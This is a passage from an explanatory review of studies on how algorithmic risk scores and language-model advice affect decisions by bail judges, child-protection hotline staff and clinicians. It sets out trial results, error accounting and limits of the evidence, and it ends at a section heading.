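| Cash bail, against the recommendation | 9.4 | 7.4 |

Judges who saw the score agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often (standard error 2.0). They set cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the score, so the score mostly changed which defendants got cash bail.

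### How the unknown errors cancel

A judge can make two kinds of error. A *wrongful release* is giving a signature bond to someone who is then rearrested. *Unnecessary bail* is setting cash bail for someone who would not have been rearrested on a signature bond. Researchers often call the second error wrongful detention, although some of these defendants pay and go home.

Wrongful releases are on record in both halves of the trial. Unnecessary bail never is, because nobody sees what a person on cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But every defendant who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond gets either a signature bond or unnecessary bail. Let *N* be the number of such people per 100 cases, and *R* the number of them who got a signature bond. Then:

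unnecessary bail = N − R

Nobody knows *N*. However, because chance decided which hearings included the score, *N* should be the same in both halves, apart from random variation. It therefore drops out of the comparison:

change in unnecessary bail = (N − R with score) − (N − R without score) = R without score − R with score

Both values of *R* are recorded. The published paper has the wrong sign in this step, but its theorem is correct. The table uses invented numbers to show that the answer doesn't depend on *N*.

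| Per 100 cases | Score withheld | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, rearrested (wrongful release) | 22 | 20 | −2 |
| Signature bond, not rearrested (*R*) | 52 | 55 | +3 |
| Cash bail | 26 | 25 | −1 |
| *Unnecessary bail if N is 60* | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| *Unnecessary bail if N is 75* | 23 | 20 | −3 |

In this example, the score prevents five errors per 100 cases: two wrongful releases and three unnecessary bails. The total number of errors remains unknown because it depends on *N*. It falls from 30 to 25 if *N* is 60, and from 45 to 40 if *N* is 75.

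The method also requires that the score affect defendants only through the choice between signature bond and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a judge could violate this requirement by telling a defendant about the score. Release conditions could be a bigger problem, because the formula also recommended how closely to supervise people, and the analysis leaves supervision out. If judges who saw a high score ordered more check-ins, a signature bond came with somewhat different conditions in the two halves of the trial.

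The real differences were small. None of the changes in error rates was statistically significant, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new arrest or a new violent crime. The published estimates appear only in charts, but Imai's slides give counts for new arrests. Without the score, 943 hearings led to 211 wrongful releases and 494 signature bonds with no new arrest. With it, 948 hearings led to 202 and 503. That works out at about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 fewer errors to between 5 and 6 more. (The slides' counts imply a rearrest rate of 28%, while the paper gives 25%, so they probably come from a slightly different version of the data.)

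Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the recommendations "do not improve" judges' accuracy. A safer conclusion is that the trial detected no improvement, because these counts can't quite rule out nine fewer errors per 100 cases, which would be a large benefit.

### Why following the score alone can only be bounded

A judge decided every case in the trial, but the formula's recommendation is known for each one. When the judge and the formula agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison between them.

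In the half without the score, judges gave signature bonds to about 21 people per 100 for whom the formula recommended cash bail. The court knows whether these people were rearrested. If 7 were and 14 were not, the judges were wrong about 7 and the formula would have been wrong about 14, which is 7 more errors.

Judges also set cash bail for about 9 people per 100 for whom the formula recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how these 9 would have behaved on a signature bond. If all of them would have been rearrested, the formula made 9 more errors, for a total of 16 more than the judge. If none would have been, the judge was wrong about all 9, and the formula made 2 fewer errors than the judge. A larger trial of the same design would still give a range rather than a single figure.

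Randomisation narrows the range somewhat because the two halves contain similar people, so records from one half fill in part of what is missing from the other. Judges who saw the score set bail against a recommendation to release for only about 7 people per 100.

Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the formula would lead to substantially more unnecessary bail than judges' decisions, with or without the score. The difference in wrongful releases was generally not significant. For non-white defendants, the formula's total error rate was also significantly higher than judges' without the score.

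This seems to contradict the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm did better than judges. One reason may be the threshold, since Dane County's formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges set it in 25%. A stricter rule will usually produce more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks people by risk as well as a judge does. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the algorithm and judges at the same release rate. A similar test could be run on the Dane County data by raising the threshold until the formula recommended bail in 25% of cases, because the same method can evaluate any rule that a computer can apply to the recorded cases.

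Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model. They gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to decide each case as a Dane County judge. It too set much more unnecessary bail than the judges did. But the model saw neither the lawyers' arguments nor the police account, and it is now well behind the best models, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model could do with the whole file.

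### How much each error should count

Counting errors equally treats a night in jail for a harmless person as exactly as bad as a new arrest. A county can instead choose a weight *w* for unnecessary bail:

total harm = wrongful releases + w × unnecessary bail

Suppose following the formula would prevent 5 wrongful releases per 100 cases but cause 10 more unnecessary bails. If an unnecessary bail does *w* times as much harm as a wrongful release, the formula is better than the judge only when *w* is below 0.5.

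With new arrests as the outcome, the data favour judges without the score over the formula once *w* reaches 1.78. Below that, including at equal weights, the overall comparison is inconclusive, although the paper's summary says that replacing the judge gives worse performance. No weight between 0.01 and 100 clearly favours the formula. For white defendants and for women, the comparison is inconclusive across that range.

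In an earlier version of the analysis, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also give thresholds for the other outcomes. The data support preferring judges at weights of 1.63 and above for missed court dates, and 0.35 and above for new violent crime. The threshold for violent crime is low, even though it is the kind of crime a court most wants to prevent, because only about 5% of defendants had a new violent offence on record. On this measure, nearly all cash bail is therefore unnecessary, and the formula recommends more of it than judges impose.

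Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where showing judges the score would help. The best simple rule was to show it only when the scores for missing court and for a new arrest were fairly high and the violence flag was on. This would prevent about one error per 100 cases compared with never showing the score.

### Why the outcomes did not change

The trial's final report is consistent with the interim analysis. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found the clearest effect on decisions among people with high scores. When the new-arrest score was 5, judges gave signature bonds to 45% of defendants if they saw the score and 58% if they did not. Most of the difference was made up by cash bail of $500 or less.

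These changes had no visible effect on new arrests, which followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. The type of bail may also have little effect on how people behave. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either.

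If the 5% estimate is right, it limits what any score could achieve. Suppose 28 of 100 people would be rearrested on signature bonds, and cash bail would prevent rearrest for 5 of them. Even a judge with perfect foresight could not reduce the number of people rearrested below 23.

The example also exposes a weakness in how the interim analysis defines a correct decision. Cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would have been rearrested on a signature bond, even if they pay the bail and are still rearrested. Bail would therefore count as correct for all 28 people in the example but would prevent a new arrest for only 5. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that a definition using the outcomes under both decisions needs stronger assumptions. Their definition keeps the derivation simple, but it measures how well a judge predicts behaviour rather than how much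 good the decision does.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that every eligible defendant in custody in Dane County would get a score from January 2020, four years before the final report.

### What a rearrest record leaves out

A new arrest is an imperfect sign of a new crime, because many crimes never lead to an arrest and some people who are arrested have done nothing wrong. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more new arrests for the same behaviour, and releasing them will look like a mistake more often. The PSA has the same bias because it counts past charges and convictions, so its scores will match new arrests more closely than they should.

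The record also counts all new arrests equally, whether for shoplifting or assault, unless the evaluator analyses violent crime separately. It omits the harm to people who lose a job or a home while jailed before trial. The weight *w* can account for that harm on average, but not for how it differs between one night in jail and three months.

Judges may also use a score in ways that error rates don't measure. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures on their decisions. For instance, a judge who had already decided to release a defendant might cite a low score to justify the decision.

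### Whether one county's result applies elsewhere

Dane County's judges already gave signature bonds in three-quarters of cases, and Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to lend defendants bail money. A risk score might have a larger effect in a court that jails more people, or where it predicts defendants' behaviour better.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA in 2014 along with other reforms. It then released more defendants without a rise in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. But the county had already been using another risk score, so the result can't show whether having a score helps. The other reforms may also explain much of the change.

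Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found results closer to Dane County's at a later stage of the criminal process, felony sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result.

The studies suggest that risk scores often change some decisions but do not reliably improve outcomes. They provide less evidence about the size of the effect in any one court. The Harvard researchers who ran the Dane County trial are conducting randomised studies of the PSA in other places, which should show whether its predictions were weak only in Dane County.

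### How a sound prediction can mislead a rational person

The judges in Dane County might have misjudged how reliable the score was. Judges can also misunderstand what a score describes. Suppose a model estimates a 20% rearrest rate for people like the defendant, and the judge must decide whether to order weekly check-ins. Even if the estimate is accurate, the decision it supports depends on whether the people in the model's data had check-ins. If they did, the check-ins may have kept the rate low, and releasing the defendant without them could be risky. If they didn't, the defendant may not need check-ins either.

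*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) models this idea mathematically, with cancer treatment as the main example. A perfectly rational doctor sees a prediction for a new patient and first uses it to update beliefs about past patients and about how well the treatment works. The doctor then uses these beliefs to choose a treatment.

A simplified version of their example shows how this can go wrong. Patients of a certain type live 4 months without a drug, and each unit adds 1 month. Past patients received 12 units, so an accurate model predicts 4 + 12 = 16 months. The doctor knows about the 4 months but is wrongly certain that past patients received 30 units. To explain the prediction, the doctor concludes that each unit adds only 0.4 months, since 4 + 0.4 × 30 = 16.

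The doctor must now choose between 10 and 20 units, and considers the higher dose worthwhile only if it adds more than 5 months. The doctor expects it to add 4 and chooses the lower dose, so the patient lives 10 months less than on the higher dose. Without the prediction, a doctor who started with roughly the right view of the drug would have chosen the higher dose.

The X-ray analysis used the principle that extra information can't make an ideal Bayesian's decisions worse on average. That principle holds only if the person's starting beliefs are right, so it doesn't apply to this doctor, who reasons perfectly from a false belief. Better reasoning would not help, and a more accurate model wouldn't help either, since the prediction was already correct.

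In simulations, Nyberg and colleagues changed one of the doctor's beliefs at a time. When the doctor was wrong only about the drug's effect, the predictions corrected the error and patients did better. But the predictions could make outcomes worse than having no prediction if the doctor was wrong about how past patients had been treated. Mistakes about other causes of survival changed a decision only when they were extreme.

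The simulations use invented data, simple linear relationships and a single prediction, and real judges and doctors are not perfect Bayesians. The model therefore shows that this kind of harm can happen, but not how often it does. The Dane County results showed no measurable harm from the score.

The PSA's designers meant it to predict how people behave when released on their own promise, but a judge could easily mistake it for a forecast of behaviour under supervision or cash bail. Nyberg and colleagues propose asking future users what they believe about the training data, simulating their decisions with and without the model, and correcting any belief that leads to harm. A court could start more simply, by printing next to each score which defendants the underlying rates come from and under what conditions they were released.

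## Child protection hotlines and departures from the risk score

In Dane County, a risk score slightly changed judges' decisions but had no measurable effect on what happened to defendants. At a child protection agency in Colorado, by contrast, staff investigated high-scoring families no more often when they could see the score, yet fewer children seem to have come to harm.

US agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, and staff often have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. A child can die if they miss a case, but an investigation can traumatize a family that has done nothing wrong, and agencies can't visit every reported family. By 2022, agencies in at least 11 states had deployed algorithms in child welfare, according to an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) count reported in WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect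 raises concerns*. Oregon stopped using its tool that year.

### From the call to the decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the first automated score of this kind in August 2016. The county still uses it, according to its Department of Human Services (DHS) web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the county handles hotline reports. If a caller alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate. Staff can choose whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. For these, a screener reviews the allegation, looks up the family in the county's database and runs the tool, which shows a score from 1 to 20. The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor makes the final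 decision. If the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, the tool recommends an investigation, and the screener needs the supervisor's explicit approval to skip it. The investigator who visits the family doesn't see the score.

The score summarises administrative records, such as earlier reports to the agency, court and jail records, and birth records. Race is not an input. Staff can look up the same records, but they have little time to go through hundreds of data elements. They also have information from the call that the score does not include, which may be what a teacher saw that morning or the news that a violent partner has moved back in.

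A Colorado agency used two cases to train its staff. In one, a child with no history gets a low score even though the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate. In the other, a child with a long history gets a high score even though the complaint doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

The score also predicts something narrower than danger, the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The county's web page describes it less precisely, as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years. Removal is a reasonable sign of serious concern, but it is also a decision by the same system that uses the score. And a child at high risk of removal will not necessarily benefit from another investigation.

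Critics also object to the tool's inputs. An analysis by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, as summarised by the MacArthur Foundation, found that the tool marked parents with disabilities as risky through behavioural health records, and that families could not amend past data. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that has long criticised the tool, reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a suit by a disabled couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. The suit names only people as defendants, but NCCPR expects the tool to come under scrutiny too.

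### When the tool showed the wrong score

For a time after the launch, a fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores. They calculated each family's correct score and compared it with the one shown to staff. In most cases the two scores were equal or close. Their data cover 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 on which staff had a choice.

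| Score on the screen | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| 11 to 15, and correct or too high | about 30% |
| 11 to 15, but too low | almost 60% |
| High enough to need a supervisor's approval to skip | 66% |
| The same, but only because of an error | 57% |

Staff did take the tool into account. Among families whose correct score put them in the top group, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. Yet when the screen showed a much lower score for one of these families, staff were just as likely to investigate. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened cases for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

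De-Arteaga and colleagues' data indicate that staff often reached the decision the correct score would have favoured. The researchers go further and conclude that staff could often recognise when a score was wrong. But staff could have reached the same decisions without noticing any error, because the correct records were still in the database. Someone who reads that a parent has lost custody twice will worry about the family whatever the displayed score is.

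Staff handled scores that were too high less well. Outside the top group, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct scores. Even in the top group, they investigated 57% of the families who had been placed there by mistake, well above the overall rate of 45%. Some of those families' correct scores were also high, so the data can't show how many investigations the error caused.

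Another weakness is that some recalculated scores reflect later information, such as a change in who the agency considers the perpetrator. An investigation could produce that information, which would make the decision to investigate look better than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores much less than the fault did.

The staff had also learned to read the records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced hotline workers made decisions closer to the scores than senior workers who had done the job without the scores. An agency whose experienced staff have all left might not catch the same errors.

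### Racial gaps with and without staff

More than half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of residents are Black. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would happen if the score alone decided which children to investigate. They applied a rule to reports from 2016 to 2018 under which every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. They also observed and interviewed staff.

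After the paper was written, the county sent corrected data. The table uses the corrected figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
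| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap was therefore much smaller when staff used the tool than it would have been with the score alone. The interviews suggest this was partly because staff discounted old records. One worker, quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), thought a prison term from ten years ago had no bearing on the family's present situation.

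As in Dane County, the comparison is complicated because the rule and the staff differ in strictness as well as judgement. The rule would have investigated about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%. Strictness is probably not the whole explanation. The published counts show that 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had scores in the top group, where skipping an investigation needed approval. A rule that investigated only that group would investigate far fewer children and still have a gap of almost 12 points between Black and white children.

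Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the exercise is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant to base decisions on the score alone. They compared reports from before and after August 2016 and found that the racial gap in investigations, initially about 11 percentage points, fell by 3.3 points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 5). The fall was concentrated among high-risk reports. This comparison is more useful to a county deciding whether to adopt a tool, but it assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Two of the three researchers also helped develop the tool. Their study may find a larger change than the table shows because it covers more years and counts reports instead of children.

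A smaller gap is not automatically an improvement, since one group may have more children in danger. The accuracy figures do not settle whether it is an improvement here. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%, but in the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that staff are not trying to predict what the model predicts, and that a decision to investigate can affect whether a child is removed from home.

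### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided several of these problems by using a randomised trial and an outcome from outside the agency. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county and included 4,681 children.

In this county, teams of about five social workers discuss each report and must agree on a response. They investigate about 30% of reports. The score again runs from 1 to 20. It comes almost entirely from records that staff could look up, and it doesn't take the current allegation into account. A score of 15 means a 14% chance of removal within two years, and a score of 20 means a 48% chance.

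The researchers randomly assigned families, not reports or teams, to two groups, and a family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. When a team looked up a family, the tool showed the children's scores only if the family was in the first group. Teams didn't have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The main outcomes come from statewide hospital records. These records cover children whether or not the agency investigated them, which largely avoids the problem of selective labels. Counting began 30 days after a child entered the trial, so that medical checks prompted by an investigation would not be mistaken for new harm.

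| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without score | Change with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 (−12%) | 0.335 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (−34%) | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.585 |

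*One visit can count in several rows.*

The 21% fall in injuries given in the paper's summary has a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%, so it just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. All six measures fell, but they overlap too much to count as six independent results.

Grimon and Mills therefore rely mainly on an index that gives the six measures equal weight. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not this way of combining them. Counting the visits that fall into any of the categories gives a 13% reduction (p = 0.100).

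Much of the effect comes from very few children. The share with extremely high values on the index, defined as the top 1% of the whole sample, was 1.5% without the score and about 0.6% with it, a difference of roughly 20 children. These are the children an agency most needs to find, but an average that depends on so few of them could be quite different in a second trial. The trial also found no significant change in new reports or removals, though it was too small to detect even large changes in removals. The trial is fairly good evidence that the score helped, but weak evidence of how much.

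### Why outcomes changed when investigation rates did not

Teams investigated children with high scores about as often as children with low ones, and seeing the score hardly changed this. An earlier draft of the paper reported that seeing the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills traced that result to 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings that didn't use the tool, and they have since removed those cases.

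A flat rate has plausible explanations. By law, the allegation often determines the decision. Many high-scoring families also already have an open case, and within the previous year investigators had visited 30% of the children with the highest score.

A team can choose better which families to investigate without changing the share it investigates at each score. Suppose two families both score 18 and the team can investigate only one. In the first, the children now live with their grandmother and an investigator visited last month. In the second, the mother's violent partner returned last week. Investigating the second family instead of the first could prevent an injury, and the investigation rate at a score of 18 would be the same either way.

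The trial offers some evidence of such a shift. Children whom teams chose not to investigate had less harm afterwards if the team had seen the score (0.06 standard deviations, significant only at the 10% level). Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had seen the score, compared with 6% when they had not. Better selection could lower total harm only if investigations protect children. Otherwise, choosing different families would only change which group the harm occurred in.

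Another result suggests that the score mainly corrected poor choices. Among children scoring 16 to 20, those whom teams investigated without seeing the score had suffered 0.24 standard deviations less harm in the previous six months than those they did not investigate. When teams saw the score, the two groups had suffered about the same amount of harm. This is a clear improvement, but it does not show that teams became good at identifying the children with the worst recent history.

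Grimon and Mills think the score changed what teams paid attention to. Because it summarized the family's history, staff could spend less effort searching for old records and more on what was new in the call. This fits the discussion notes, in which teams that saw the score were more likely to mention siblings or custody (up 4.1 percentage points, p = 0.059) and to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior" (up 4.3 points, p = 0.039). Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

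This would also explain how a score can help people who could have looked up almost all the information it is based on. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment had already seen the image that the AI used, but a social worker can't properly review hundreds of records in a few minutes. The trial can't rule out a simpler explanation, that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to consider the family's history. A third group that saw only a written reminder would test this.

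The paper goes further and describes staff and algorithm as complementary. No case in the trial was decided by the score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favour the algorithm, for example that children whom only the staff would have investigated would have been just as safe without an investigation. When they assumed realistic benefits from an investigation, staff with the score still did better than the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore supports augmentation, while complementarity remains plausible but unproven.

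### Testing whether staff know something the model doesn't

The main reason to let staff depart from a risk score is that they may have information the score doesn't use. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) proposes a way to check whether they do, by comparing cases with the same recorded data, which no model using only those data could tell apart.

Take two families with identical records and therefore identical scores. After hearing the calls, a screener rates the danger at 60% for one and 30% for the other. Later, a child in one of the families is seriously hurt. Suppose there are eight such pairs, with one injured child in each. If the ratings contain nothing beyond the records, the higher rating will belong to the injured child's family about half the time, as in a coin toss. If it does so in seven of the eight pairs, the probability of doing at least that well by luck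 is:

(8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 9/256, or about 3.5%

The full test randomly swaps the two ratings within each pair, many times over, and counts how often the swapped ratings fit the outcomes as well as the real ones did. If that rarely happens, the ratings contain information that the data lack. Exact matches are rare in large databases, so the cases in a pair are usually only similar, and a small difference in their recorded data could be mistaken for expertise.

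Alur and co-authors applied the test to emergency physicians treating patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients contained information that a common risk score did not. Having extra information doesn't make the physicians more accurate than the score, just as it didn't make Meehl's clinicians more accurate. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) therefore uses human judgement selectively. Its method groups cases that no model in a given class can distinguish, then uses human judgement in the groups where it adds information.

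At a hotline, the test would need care because the decision affects the outcome. If an investigation prevents an injury, the screener who asked for it will appear wrong. Using removal as the outcome creates the opposite error. A court is unlikely to remove a child whom nobody has investigated, so even a screener who picked families at random would seem to predict removals. One solution would be to have screeners rate the reports that the law requires the county to investigate anyway, so that their ratings could not change which families got a visit.

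### What a low rate of following the score shows

If hotline staff rarely change a decision because of a risk score, a more accurate score will not help much through its recommendations alone. A low rate of such changes doesn't show whether staff are right to depart from the score. They may be using what they heard in the call, or they may be ignoring useful evidence.

The reasons workers give for departing from a score don't show whether the departure was right either. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of team discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their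 decision to match it. Both criticisms are true of these tools, but they apply to every family, so they can be used to justify a bad departure as easily as a good one.

A high rate of agreement with the score would be no more reassuring than a low one, as with the radiologists who came to reject fewer of the AI's findings. The score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but staff have to judge whether an investigation would help, so even staff who always judged correctly would sometimes depart from it.

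An agency can follow up the families whose high scores its staff overrode. In the Colorado trial, children who had the top score of 20 but were not investigated later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average if teams had not seen the score, and about 0.1 above if they had. The difference is again only borderline significant (p = 0.070). Teams investigated top-scoring children about equally often in both groups, so an audit that counted only how often staff followed the score would not have shown this difference.

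## Language models that advise clinicians and the effect on patients

In the Colorado trial, showing teams a risk score seems to have reduced harm to children, even though the teams investigated no more often. By contrast, in a trial of a language model in Kenyan clinics, reviewers thought that clinicians who had the model's help recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial could not show that their patients did better.

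A model's knowledge can fail to benefit a patient for several reasons. The clinician may leave out facts the model needs, ignore a correct answer, or act on one when the patient would have recovered anyway. Researchers have measured quality at different stages between the model's answer and the patient's outcome, and the results tend to look better at the early stages than in patient outcomes.

### Physicians with GPT-4

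*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised test with 50 American physicians in late 2023. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as medical reference sites, and half could also consult GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases directly, its median score was 92%.

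Goh and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting may explain the gap. They had refined their own prompts over several attempts, while the physicians wrote whatever came to mind. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test this explanation or alternatives, such as physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

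The scoring probably widened the gap too. Most of the points were for written reasoning and a blank scored zero, which favors a model that fills in every box over a physician who is short of time. The model's score also comes from only three attempts at six cases, so the interval for its lead over physicians who worked without it runs from 2 to 30 points.

GPT-4 is several generations old, but later studies also find modest gains. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that physicians were more accurate with a language model than without one, with a Hedges' g of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). Their 2026 update covers 42 studies and puts the effect at 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). Goh and colleagues planned their trial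 assuming that scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points. On that scale, 0.22 is between 3 and 4 points, a gain their trial was too small to rule out.

The augmentation these figures measure depends on what the physicians had without the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians went from 70.8% correct unaided to 82.6% with a language model, but consulting any other source might also have helped. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a trial in which 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases. Those who consulted a certified AI tool went from 22% to 33% correct, and those who used ordinary search tools went from 23% to 35%. But the AI group took less than half as long, 94 seconds per case compared with 206.

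### Members of the public with three models

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, kept and analysed the conversations, so they could see where the information was lost. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations, such as having a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

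Each person was randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group gave 600 responses.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
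| Model talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The first loss happened because the models often lacked facts they needed and only the participants had. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those 16 participants added more symptoms later. Doctors are trained to ask for missing information.

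The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions participants listed at the end. Participants therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. The scoring exaggerates this loss somewhat because one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer, which favored longer lists, and participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average.

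The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of people who used a model (1.45 to 2.13). Roughly 43% of people in each group chose correctly what to do. The models alone chose correctly 56% of the time, so even perfect communication would have left many wrong decisions.

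Bean and colleagues also tested the models in two ways that did not involve human participants, and neither would have shown a developer the problems people had when using the models. The models did well on multiple-choice exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. When a second language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but the situations in which it succeeded did not match those in which real people did.

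The participants were not ill and were describing symptoms they had read about. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests would lead to better results with real users, and only a new study with real people could settle that.

### How AI Consult works

AI Consult avoids part of this problem because clinicians don't have to prompt it. Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into the electronic record its clinicians already use. Most of these clinicians are *clinical officers*, who complete three years of academic training and a one-year internship. They often see patients without a doctor to consult.

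The first version of Penda's tool, in early 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version that researchers later tested checks the record each time a clinician finishes one of its five parts: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. GPT-4o then returns one of three signals. Green means no concern. Yellow marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. Red marks a serious concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

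Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how much the timing of the check and the threshold for alerts mattered. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold. As Sorkin and Woods described, the best threshold depends on how people respond to the alarms.

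AI Consult responds to something the clinician has already decided or written, like the safety net in Germany's PRAIM study. It has access only to the record, so anything the clinician notices but doesn't type remains the clinician's private information.

### The 2025 study

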